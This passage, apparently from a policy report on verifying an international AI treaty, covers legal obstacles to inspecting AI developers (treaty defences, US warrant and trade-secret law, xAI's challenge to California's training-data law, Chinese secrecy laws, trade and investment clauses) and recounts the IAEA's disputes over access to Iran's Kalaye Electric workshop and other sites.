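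Even so, the tribunal struggled to get the documents. Croatia opened its archives more fully only after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999. In 2004 the appeals chamber relied partly on the new material when it overturned most of Blaškić's convictions and cut his sentence from 45 years to nine. Croatia had therefore been withholding evidence that helped the accused, so an inspectorate should not assume that whatever a state hides is incriminating.

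### Necessity, force majeure and consent

International law also recognises a few general defences for breaking a promise. A state that relies on one must prove it, partly because it is often the only party that knows the facts. The International Law Commission's articles define three that a host state might try.

*Necessity* covers an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest of the state from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states, and the state must not have helped to cause the emergency. Hungary invoked this defence after abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube because of environmental fears. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the defence exists but rejected it in Hungary's case, because Hungary had other ways to deal with the danger and had helped to cause the situation.

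A company's lost profits would rarely count as an essential interest of the state. Even if a government argued that its leading AI company was vital to the national economy or defence, refusing inspection would still have to be the only way to protect the company. Managed access is usually another way, though it may cost more.

One difficult case would arise if hackers had broken into the inspectorate's computers and inspectors were due to collect measurements from which a thief could reconstruct a dangerous model. A host state might then reasonably refuse to let that data leave the building. Its argument would be more about security than commerce, and it would justify only a delay, because the duty to admit inspectors returns when the danger ends.

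*Force majeure* means that an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to keep its promise. A flood that closes the data centre might qualify. A company's refusal to cooperate does not, because the state can use its police and courts to compel the company. France tried this defence after it removed two of its agents early from a Pacific atoll where it had promised New Zealand to keep them. Arbitrators rejected it in 1990, holding that performance must be absolutely impossible, not just harder or more burdensome. A state also cannot rely on an obstacle it created itself, such as a new law that forbids inspections.

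*Consent* is the defence most likely to work, but it has to come from the other states, not from the company. If the United States agreed to skip one Chinese data centre under a treaty between the two countries, China would not breach the treaty by keeping that site closed. Under a treaty with more parties, American consent would not excuse China's refusal toward the others. A state also owes only what it agreed to, as Iran argued in 2003 when it resisted sampling at a workshop in Tehran.

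Consent can also build up when parties don't object. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. If every party let companies turn inspectors away for ten years without protest, a government could argue that the parties had come to read the treaty as allowing it. An inspectorate that accepts a refusal to preserve good relations should therefore put on record that it does not accept the reason given.

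### Wording that would settle the question for AI

The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent most of these arguments. No government has proposed the following terms, but each deals with a weakness in the precedents:

- **Access as a result.** Each state shall give inspectors access to every covered site on its territory, whoever owns or operates it. This avoids arguments about whether the company acted for the state, or whether the state tried hard enough.
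- **Laws in place first.** Before the treaty takes effect for it, each state shall have laws that let its officials open a site when a company refuses. Britain lacked adequate laws in the 1860s, and found that out only after the ship had sailed.
- **Protection without a veto.** At the host state's request, inspectors shall accept measures to protect trade secrets, provided that they can still establish the facts listed in an annex. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol is the model, but its test of what is "necessary" is open to dispute. A list is harder to argue with.
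- **A referee with a deadline.** If the two sides cannot agree on those measures within 24 hours, a standing referee with technical staff shall decide in a closed session. Until then the operator shall leave its chips, logs and storage untouched.
- **No defence of commercial loss.** A state may not cite harm to a company's business as necessity. The commission's own article allows a treaty to exclude that defence.

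The annex would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. For a limit on the size of training runs, it might list the number of chips, the hours they ran and the total computation used, but not the architecture or the contents of the training data. If a state later refused to let inspectors count chips, it could not claim that the treaty was unclear. If the annex referred only to "relevant information", every inspection could become a new negotiation over company secrets.

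The other weak point is who would settle a dispute. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a dispute between them would reach the court only if they agreed to send it there. Unless the treaty named its own arbitrator and bound both countries in advance to accept the ruling, a state could be clearly in breach and still refuse inspectors. The other state would then have to decide whether to keep complying. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would allow it to suspend a two-party treaty over a material breach, which includes breaking a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty that depends on inspection, the duty to admit inspectors is almost certainly such a provision.

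## National laws and trade agreements that protect company secrets

A government cannot cite its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty, but those laws still bind its officials and companies. If American officials led foreign inspectors into a private data centre without legal authority, a judge could order them out. A Chinese engineer who answered foreign inspectors' questions could go to prison. To keep a promise of access, a government therefore has to remove these legal obstacles first. The United States did so for chemical weapons inspectors in 1998, and its statute is probably the best existing model for an AI access law.

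### Getting through the door

In September 1975 an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency asked to look around Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow sent the inspector away because he had no warrant.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled five to three that federal workplace safety inspectors needed consent or a warrant to enter a business, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes. But the Court made the warrant easy to get. Without evidence that a firm had broken the rules, inspectors could still get one by showing a judge that they had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria. For AI, officials could draw data centres at random from a register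 of all sites above a certain number of chips, and explain the draw to a judge.

The U.S. Supreme Court left an exception for closely regulated industries, where inspectors may not need a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI developers have no comparable history of government supervision, so a law that relied on the exception would invite a lawsuit that a warrant procedure would avoid.

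Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary commercial plants, because many chemicals with peaceful uses can also go into weapons. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires the government to ask for the company's consent first, and the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the type of inspection.

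For a routine inspection, the government gives a judge a sworn statement that the convention is in force, that the plant falls under it, and that the treaty body chose the site by the agreed procedure. The statement also lists the areas and documents to be searched. The judge must then promptly issue the warrant. The judge hears the request without the company unless the government asks otherwise, and none of the requirements for the warrant involves weighing the company's trade secrets against the treaty. Anyone who then wilfully keeps the inspectors out breaks the law.

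When another member state demands a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which must be based on probable cause and name the things to be searched for. Congress arguably set a stricter standard than it had to, since *Barlow's* had accepted a lower one for administrative searches. As a result, the most urgent inspections face the highest legal bar, even though the accusing state might have only satellite images and an informant it refuses to name. If an AI treaty worked the same way, an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use might not persuade an American judge to issue a warrant.

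The Act accepts consent from the owner or from the operator, occupant or agent in charge. This works for a chemical plant occupied by one company. In a rented data centre, however, the cloud provider may consent to an inspection of chips that a customer is using to train a model, even if the customer objects. An AI law would need to specify whose consent counts for which equipment, or require a warrant whenever the provider or the customer objects.

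### Paying for lost secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to get its pesticides approved. It objected when Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to publish some of the data and to use it to judge competitors' applications.

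The outcome depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each batch of data. Before October 1972, the pesticide statute contained no such guarantee, so Monsanto could not count on secrecy. From then until September 1978, companies could mark information as a trade secret and the law guaranteed its confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After that, companies knew from the amended statute what the agency might do with their data, so those that still submitted it lost no protection they had been led to expect. Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the programme, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

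For an AI treaty, the decision is a reason to legislate early. If a statute tells developers what inspectors will be able to see before they start their next training runs, they will struggle to claim that they expected complete secrecy. A careless promise of confidentiality now could be expensive to withdraw.

This reasoning is weaker for a developer that trains a model for its own use, because it has asked the government for nothing, whereas Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily in return for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), about a scheme that made growers hand over part of their raisin crop, the Court refused to extend the *Monsanto* reasoning to ordinary commerce. It remarked that raisins, unlike pesticides, are a healthy snack. AI companies would want judges to treat their models as ordinary products, but a government that had just signed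 a treaty about the dangers of advanced AI would have a good case for treating them as dangerous ones.

Inspection also differs from publication, which destroys a trade secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. A trade secret survives inspection if the inspector must keep it confidential, so a company would probably have a legal claim only if something leaked.

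Under the 1998 Act, a company that sues the government over secrets lost through an inspection must first show that staff of the treaty body took or divulged its proprietary information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, the information's value and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the usual rule that it cannot be sued without its consent. The company must give the government a year's notice before filing suit in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government must use that year to seek redress through diplomacy.

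These rules would be generous to an AI company. Suppose that eight months after inspectors visit a company, a rival releases a model that uses the company's unpublished training trick. The timing would support the company's claim that the inspection caused a leak. AI researchers often hit on the same idea independently, but the government would find it hard to prove that this had happened. Taxpayers might therefore compensate some companies for leaks that never occurred, which seems tolerable compared with leaving a treaty unverified.

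An inspector whose leak leads to a judgment against the United States faces sanctions for at least ten years, including a freeze on assets in the country. The same sanctions apply to any foreign person or company that knowingly helped. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, though the President can waive them. The government must also report to Congress each year on possible industrial espionage by inspectors and on companies that claim to have lost trade secrets.

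### xAI's challenge to California

No American court has ruled on whether AI developers must admit inspectors. The closest current case concerns a duty to publish under California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), the law does not require developers to disclose weights, system architecture or the full contents of their datasets.

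Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about the data used to train generative AI. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models, as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The company argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague. The day after suing, it posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

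On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had written about the AI industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Without such specifics he could not tell a secret from common knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published summaries without going to court, which made it harder to believe that a summary must reveal anything vital.

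The company could fix that part of its case with better evidence. A court can take the details under seal, so a company can describe a secret to a judge without publishing it. A company that objects to an inspection could also describe its secrets under seal.

xAI came closer with its free speech argument, on which Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" of success, though not a likelihood. Laws that make companies speak directly to the public generally face the strictest review. He thought that AB 2013 probably escaped it because it gives customers information about a product they might buy. An inspection looks more like a report to the government, and judges in the same circuit have been more lenient about those. The company's argument would therefore lose much of its force against inspectors. Speech claims may still matter if inspectors want engineers to write explanations or give opinions.

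The Ninth Circuit had already rejected a similar property claim in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Drug companies argued that an Oregon law requiring them to disclose price information took their trade secrets. The court found that their claim failed the usual tests, at least as a challenge to the whole law. The industry's lobby, PhRMA, asked the Supreme Court to consider whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have any protected expectation that their secrets will stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. That question goes back to a sentence in *Monsanto* that puzzled Justice Sandra Day O'Connor at the time. She pointed out that pesticides were no less regulated after 1972, when the Court thought Monsanto could expect secrecy, than before. A ruling for the drug companies might help AI developers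 a little, but AI is so lightly regulated that governments could not rely much on that sentence against them anyway.

xAI's appeal reached the same court on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited recent decisions on drug prices and climate reporting, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The climate decision cuts both ways. Nine days earlier the court had let California require large companies to report their own emissions but not those of suppliers and customers, as the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains. The court had not ruled on xAI's appeal by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

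Before the ruling, Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, noted that California might serve part of the public interest by requiring disclosure to regulators instead of to everyone. Treaty inspections would similarly limit who sees the information. In Hattingh (2026), *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, he also expects laws aimed at catastrophic risks to be easier to defend in court than AB 2013, because the public interest is more pressing and they exempt trade secrets. The same public interest could support an inspection treaty, but the treaty could not exempt all trade secrets because inspectors would have to see some of them.

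### Exceptions that Congress kept

Two provisions of the 1998 Act are inconsistent with the treaty it implements. The first prohibits sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to laboratories abroad for analysis, although the convention provides for analysis in designated laboratories outside the inspected country. The second lets the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention lets the inspected state protect sensitive equipment but gives it no such general right of refusal.

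A similar ban for AI would complicate the proposal to rerun sample jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre would have to be in the United States, and China would have to be confident that nobody there could tamper with the results. If China adopted the same rule, each side would have to trust equipment on the other's territory.

The President's power to refuse inspections that "may pose a threat" to national security is a bigger problem. American officials already treat leading AI models as a matter of national security, so almost any inspection of a leading developer could meet that test. China is unlikely to accept such an exception in American law without writing one of its own.

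The Act's list of protected data would also need changes. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not look at certain data, including financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data. Chemical factories usually keep research files separate from production records, but a training run is both research and production, so a company could call almost every log research data.

An AI treaty would also have to deal with export controls. Under American rules, letting a foreigner see controlled technology can count as exporting it to the foreigner's country, even if this happens inside the United States. An engineer who explained the design of an advanced chip to a Chinese inspector could therefore need a licence. The regulations contain exceptions for items that nuclear and chemical inspectors need for their official work, and the government could add one for AI inspectors.

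### Chinese law

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and in economic development as well as military and diplomatic matters. A company's commercial information can therefore become a state secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his employer, a US consultancy, buy a database on Chinese oil wells. His defence argued that the authorities had classified the information only after the sale.

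Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval, even if the data is not classified. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million in serious cases, and may lose their licences. It is debatable whether an international inspectorate is a law enforcement body, but a cautious company would ask for permission first. Inspectors who read logs from abroad would also face China's rules on data exports, because Chinese regulators treat remote access from outside the country as an export.

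Neither law rules out inspections. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, and the state secrets law allows officials to approve the release of secrets to foreigners. China has also hosted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections. If Beijing ratified an AI treaty, it could give general approval in advance to release the facts inspectors need, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran.

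Individuals face more danger in China than in the United States. A company that refuses an American inspector risks a warrant, but a Chinese engineer who says too much risks prison, and may not know beforehand which facts the authorities consider secret. Unless the law protects people who answer inspectors' questions, many will say as little as possible, and other states might mistake their fear for concealment.

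### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Several recent trade agreements stop governments from demanding that foreign companies hand over source code, the instructions that programmers write. Negotiators feared that a government could require disclosure as a condition of entering its market and pass what it learned to local competitors. AI companies could cite these clauses against inspectors who want to read training code.

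Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) forbids a government to require access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

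The exception covers regulators "of a Party", so it does not directly cover an international inspector. The most obvious remedy is for the national regulator to demand the code and have inspectors work beside its staff, although the article mentions making the code available only to the regulator. A visit to one data centre to check one declared run looks like a specific inspection, but permanent monitoring of every run probably does not.

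The ban often would not apply to an inspection. It covers only access required as a condition for selling or using the software, and a treaty could require inspection of a training run without making it such a condition. Inspection would become one if the finished model were prohibited as a penalty for refusal. The clause also may not cover weights, since they are numbers that a computer has produced, not instructions that a person has written. Inspectors can test a model's dangerous abilities without reading any code.

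Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, has no similar exception for regulators' inspections. But it excludes software for critical infrastructure and protects only mass-market software, which is unlikely to include training code that a company never sells.

The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom is stricter because its Article 207 bans demands for the other side's source code even when they are not a condition of sale. It has an exception for regulators protecting the public safety of users online, which applies more clearly to a dangerous chatbot than to a secret training run. Courts and competition authorities also have exceptions, but none of the exceptions mentions international bodies.

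The agreements' security clauses provide a broader exception. Under both the USMCA and the CPTPP, a government may take measures that "it considers necessary" to meet its obligations on international peace and security or to protect its essential security interests. This wording leaves much of the judgment to the government, and a treaty on dangerous AI would be a natural reason to invoke the clauses. The security clause in the agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom is narrower. It covers matters such as arms, nuclear material, emergencies in international relations and duties under the UN Charter, so the two sides would do better to agree on an explicit exception.

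Neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP, and no agreement between them contains a source code clause. The closest provision is Article 1.9 of their 2020 "Phase One" trade deal, which requires Chinese authorities to ask companies only for the information they need, show it only to officials who need it, and keep it from outside experts who compete with the company. The same rules would be sensible for inspectors of AI developers.

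Only governments can bring complaints under these source code clauses. A company that objected to an inspection would have to persuade its own government to complain, which would be difficult if that government had signed the AI treaty. A government outside the treaty would be free to complain.

### Investor claims

Foreign investors have a more direct remedy, because many investment treaties let them take the host state to arbitration for expropriation, meaning the seizure of their property or a measure so damaging that it amounts to seizure. If an inspectorate leaked an AI company's secrets, the company could argue that the host state had destroyed its investment and treated it unfairly.

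Arbitrators have been reluctant to treat ordinary regulation as expropriation. Philip Morris, the tobacco company, challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packs, which included health warnings covering 80% of the pack. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), another tribunal held that a non-discriminatory measure for a public purpose is normally not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to adopt it. This is close to the reasoning in *Monsanto*, and it also implies that a government trying to attract a data centre should not promise the owners that it will never be inspected.

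A company's claim under an investment treaty would be stronger if inspectors visited only foreign companies, or if the government let a domestic competitor see the results. The company would also need a treaty that covers its claim. The United States and China have no investment treaty in force with each other, and the USMCA gives most American investors in Mexico no claim for indirect expropriation. A company might set up a subsidiary in a country with a more favourable treaty, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris restructured its Australian business through Hong Kong after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and in 2015 arbitrators dismissed its claim as an abuse of rights.

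An investor who won a claim would usually receive compensation, but the inspections would continue. For a government with a large AI industry, the sums could be enormous, so the threat of claims may discourage it from signing an inspection agreement. Once it had signed, it would still have to admit inspectors even if it paid compensation.

### What an access law would change

A state could deal with nearly all of this in one statute, passed when it ratifies the treaty. No state has such a law for AI. The table shows what such a statute might contain, based on the 1998 Act where it offers a model.

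| Obstacle | Provision in the access law | What a company or state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Search of private premises | A judge issues a warrant once officials show that the site is covered and that the inspectorate chose it by the agreed procedure | Insist on the warrant, which costs hours or days |
| Property in trade secrets | Notice of what inspectors may see, and compensation for leaks | Sue for money after a leak |
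| Export controls | A standing licence for accredited inspectors | Object to a particular inspector |
| State secrets and data laws | Approval in advance for the facts in the treaty's annex, and immunity for staff who supply them | Classify information outside the annex |
| Source code clauses | The national regulator demands the code, and inspectors work with its staff | Complain, if a state outside the treaty takes up the case |
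| Investment treaties | The same rules for domestic and foreign companies | Seek compensation in arbitration |

Slow national legislation can delay inspections for years after a treaty takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law implementing it until October 1998. President Clinton gave the Commerce Department the power to obtain warrants for commercial sites only in June 1999, and the first inspectors reached American commercial plants in 2000. For three years, the United States could demand that other countries open their chemical industries to inspection while its own stayed closed. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

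## Kalaye Electric: a commercial front at an undeclared nuclear site

Trade secret laws are based on the assumption that a company does the business it claims to do. Iran's atomic energy organisation secretly tested machines for enriching uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. The company was reportedly registered as a watch factory, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. In February 2003, Iran refused to let nuclear inspectors from the IAEA visit, and it did not let them take samples until August.

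The watch factory helped to hide the site from people who had never heard of it. But when inspectors asked for Kalaye Electric by name, Iran argued that they had no right to be there, and did not cite the watch business or trade secrets.

### What Iran had to declare

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. To raise that share, or enrich the uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs usually take about 90%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upward and as low enriched below that.

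Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, required it to report its nuclear material and the facilities that handled it. Iran did not have to report a workshop that only made centrifuge parts. But if anyone there had fed uranium gas into a centrifuge, the workshop was a nuclear facility, and Iran had broken the agreement by not declaring it.

The fullest public record of the case is a series of four IAEA reports titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, sent the first to its governing board in June 2003, and the others followed in August 2003, November 2003 and February 2004.

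### Six months of refusals

In August 2002 the press reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear site at Natanz. ElBaradei visited in late February 2003, and Iranian officials showed him two enrichment plants under construction, one of them designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had not declared either plant, and its arrangements with the agency did not require it to do so until 180 days before uranium arrived.

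During the same visit the inspectors asked about public reports of enrichment work at Kalaye Electric. Iranian officials admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but said that the centrifuge programme had used no nuclear material there or anywhere else, because all testing had been by simulation. The IAEA asked to see the workshop and take samples. Iran declined, saying that it would have to allow this only if it had an Additional Protocol in force, and it had not signed one.

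The IAEA accepted part of this argument, conceding in its June report that a factory for centrifuge parts is "not a nuclear facility required to be declared". The agency had based its request on Iran's stated policy of transparency, not on a legal right.

In March Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop but kept one building shut. Officials said the building was used for storage and that they had no keys. In May the inspectors saw the whole site but still could not take samples. Iran said it would consider allowing sampling when agency experts visited in June, but then turned the inspectors away, according to CBS News' *Iran Blocks Nuclear Watchdogs*.

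On 20 June Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, defended the refusal on state television. He said Iran had no problem with sampling as such, but "this location is not a nuclear location", so sampling there went beyond what Iran had agreed to. If Iran gave way once, he said, "tomorrow ten other locations may be named".

The agency asked again in July. Iranian officials said they were not yet willing and wanted to propose a comprehensive solution to all the questions about enrichment. Later that month they offered a timetable. Inspectors took samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August, about five and a half months after their first request.

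By then, according to the IAEA's August report, there had been "considerable modification of the premises" since March, which might make the samples less accurate. Iran said it was converting the workshop from a store into a laboratory for testing materials without damaging them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, inspectors found walls removed and large parts of the complex repainted. Iran called these normal renovations.

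### How environmental sampling works

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic uranium particles and measure their enrichment. Work with uranium gas tends to leave such particles behind, and they are very hard to remove completely. At a new plant, the IAEA takes baseline samples before any nuclear material arrives, so that it can later tell what the plant has added. The baseline samples from the pilot plant at Natanz already contained highly enriched particles, although Iran said that no nuclear material had entered the building. Iran blamed parts it had bought abroad.

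Finding a uranium particle at a site does not show who brought it there. Samples from nuclear laboratories in Tehran contained depleted uranium (uranium with less uranium-235 than natural uranium) that did not appear in Iran's records. Iran suggested that some of it had come from shielded containers supplied by other countries. The agency compared the particles with samples from those countries and concluded that this was possible.

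Sampling also poses a fairly small threat to trade secrets. A swab can show whether a room has held uranium and what kind, but not how a machine works or who buys it. A company whose secret was an unusual alloy might want a promise that the laboratory would test only for nuclear material, and that promise would be easy to give.

Iran let inspectors walk through the entire workshop in May but refused swabs until August. An owner worried about manufacturing secrets would more likely have allowed the swabs and refused the visit, because a trained visitor learns much more about production by looking around than by taking swabs. The refusal makes more sense if Iran was worried that the swabs would detect uranium.

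Inspectors could use the same comparison with AI companies. A developer that let them interview its engineers but not count its chips would be guarding the less valuable secret. That would not prove a violation, but it would give inspectors good reason to ask what the count might show.

### What Iran admitted in October

On 12 September the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to take a list of steps it called "essential and urgent", so Iran could not use a dispute to delay them. Four days later the agency told Iran that the August samples from Kalaye Electric contained highly enriched and low enriched uranium, neither of which matched anything Iran had declared.

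In early October Iranian officials told inspectors that they had scrapped all the centrifuges from the workshop. Iran had in fact stored the machines elsewhere in Tehran, and it showed them to the inspectors at the end of the month. In a letter dated 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium hexafluoride. It later said that the tests ran between 1999 and 2002 and enriched uranium to 1.2%.

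The gas came from about a tonne that Iran had imported in 1991 without telling the IAEA. In March 2003 inspectors had noticed that one cylinder was too light, and 1.9 kg turned out to be missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, and by August it had added that the gas might have evaporated because the storage area reached 55°C in summer. Samples from the storage area contained traces of the gas, but the agency judged the explanation "not technically credible". Iran had used the missing 1.9 kg, about 0.2% of the shipment, in the centrifuge tests.

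The agency's experts had doubted Iran's denial before anyone took swabs at the workshop. After a visit in June, they concluded that Iran could not have brought the machines at Natanz to that level using only published information and computer simulation, and that someone must have run uranium gas through a centrifuge. Their conclusion did not establish where this had happened, but it gave the agency a reason for suspicion besides Iran's refusal.

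It is unclear when Iran took the test equipment apart. The IAEA's November report gives the end of 2002, but the February 2004 report gives the spring of 2003. If the later date is right, Iran was dismantling the evidence at about the time it was arguing over access.

The November report concludes that Iran should have declared the workshop as a nuclear facility, and that it had often failed to cooperate "through concealment". But at that point the agency had found no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme.

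The highly enriched particles remained a puzzle for longer. Uranium enriched to 36% came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye Electric, and in February 2004 the agency doubted that contaminated imports could explain so much of it. In 2005, according to Iran Watch, it found that imported components were the likely source of the particles. So anyone who had concluded from the refusal that Iran was making highly enriched uranium in the workshop would probably have been wrong. As far as we know, Iran was hiding a series of small experiments there with less than 2 kg of natural uranium gas. A refusal can be good evidence that a state is hiding something without being good evidence of the worst possibility.

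### A legal argument that assumed its own conclusion

Iran's argument about scope was reasonable if the workshop had only ever made parts, but the inspectors wanted to check whether that was true. Iran used its own unverified statement about the workshop to refuse the inspection that could have shown it to be false. An AI treaty that covered only data centres above a certain number of chips would invite the same argument about any site said to be below the threshold.

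The government also could not blame an uncooperative owner for keeping the inspectors out, because Kalaye Electric was a subsidiary of its own atomic energy organisation.

The question of what Iran had to declare came up again in early 2004. Iran had described its October declaration as the full picture of its nuclear activities, but had left out its work on a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2. When the IAEA asked why, officials first said they had been short of time. In February they argued, among other things, that only the Additional Protocol required them to report it. The IAEA found the first explanation "difficult to comprehend", since Iran had moved the P-2 equipment only a few months before.

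Aghazadeh's warning about ten more locations had some basis, since the IAEA did go on to ask for more. In July it asked to visit two places near Hashtgerd, west of Tehran. It visited three locations in an industrial complex in October and a series of workshops in January 2004. But the agency had been asking about the Hashtgerd sites since May, before Iran had conceded anything on sampling. It asked because of public reports about those sites, so refusing samples at Kalaye Electric would not have prevented the requests.

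A government with nothing to hide could still share Aghazadeh's worry, particularly if its rivals were supplying the tips. A treaty can address this worry by limiting the number of visits to undeclared sites each year, as Khrushchev's offer of three inspections would have done in 1963, or by requiring the inspectorate to show its evidence to a referee first. Iran's agreement did neither, and without such limits a state can refuse a first request on the grounds that many more will follow.

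### Kolahdouz, and visits that find nothing

Public reports had claimed that Iran was enriching uranium at the industrial complex, which was at Kolahdouz in western Tehran. Iran denied it. On 5 October 2003 inspectors visited the three locations that matched the reports, saw no work connected with enrichment, and took samples. Kolahdouz was not on the agency's February 2004 list of unresolved questions. Iran's denial seems to have been true, and letting the inspectors in did more to establish that than a legal argument about scope would have.

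But inspectors can arrive too late to see what a site was used for. On 12 August they had visited Lashkar Ab'ad, one of the sites near Hashtgerd, and found a laser laboratory with no sign of enrichment work. Inspectors took samples there on 6 October, and within four weeks Iran admitted that it had set up a pilot plant at the site in 2000 to enrich uranium with lasers. It had run experiments there until early 2003, then dismantled the equipment in May, three months before the August visit, and moved it to a store in the nearby city of Karaj.

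An inspection case can reopen years after it appears settled. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note* points out that the IAEA found no contamination at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran had razed, and that in 2005 it described Iran's account of the demolition as coherent. But in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that Lavisan-Shian had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme. Iran rejects that assessment and says the matter was settled long ago.

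### The workshops of January 2004

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and agreed to act as if it were already in force. The following month the agency visited the workshops, most of which belonged to military industries, that had made centrifuge parts. It wanted samples that might explain why Iranian-made parts carried traces of enriched uranium.

Iran let the inspectors take those samples, but not photograph with the agency's cameras or use their own electronic equipment. An internal IAEA document called the visit "managed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says*. Iran had falsely told the agency's board that it had granted "full and unrestricted access".

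But the restrictions were not unreasonable. A military factory has secrets unrelated to uranium, and a ban on cameras protects many of them while still letting inspectors wipe surfaces for samples. The visits also revealed two subsidiaries of Kalaye Electric, and it turned out that Iran had hidden the workshop's centrifuges at one of them, Pars Trash.

The camera ban had a drawback, because inspectors without photographs have to rely on notes and memory to tell whether a room has changed since their last visit. An operator could solve this by taking the photographs itself and keeping them on site under the inspectorate's seal. That would protect the factory's secrets without making it easier to alter the building undetected.

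### The carpet cleaners of Turquzabad

Another cover story attracted attention fifteen years after Kalaye Electric. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had a "secret atomic warehouse" in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, and had removed 15 kg of radioactive material from it. Iran said the site was a carpet-cleaning factory, according to the BBC's *Iran nuclear deal*. Reuters reported that inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found traces of processed uranium.

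Iran did not refuse this visit. According to the International Crisis Group, Iran's representative at the IAEA stressed that it had given full access and allowed sampling. But the cover story had probably served its purpose years before anyone asked for access, and little was left to see when the inspectors arrived, almost five months after the speech. The IAEA (2022) concluded that nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both had left the site in 2018, and complained that Iran had not revealed where they went.

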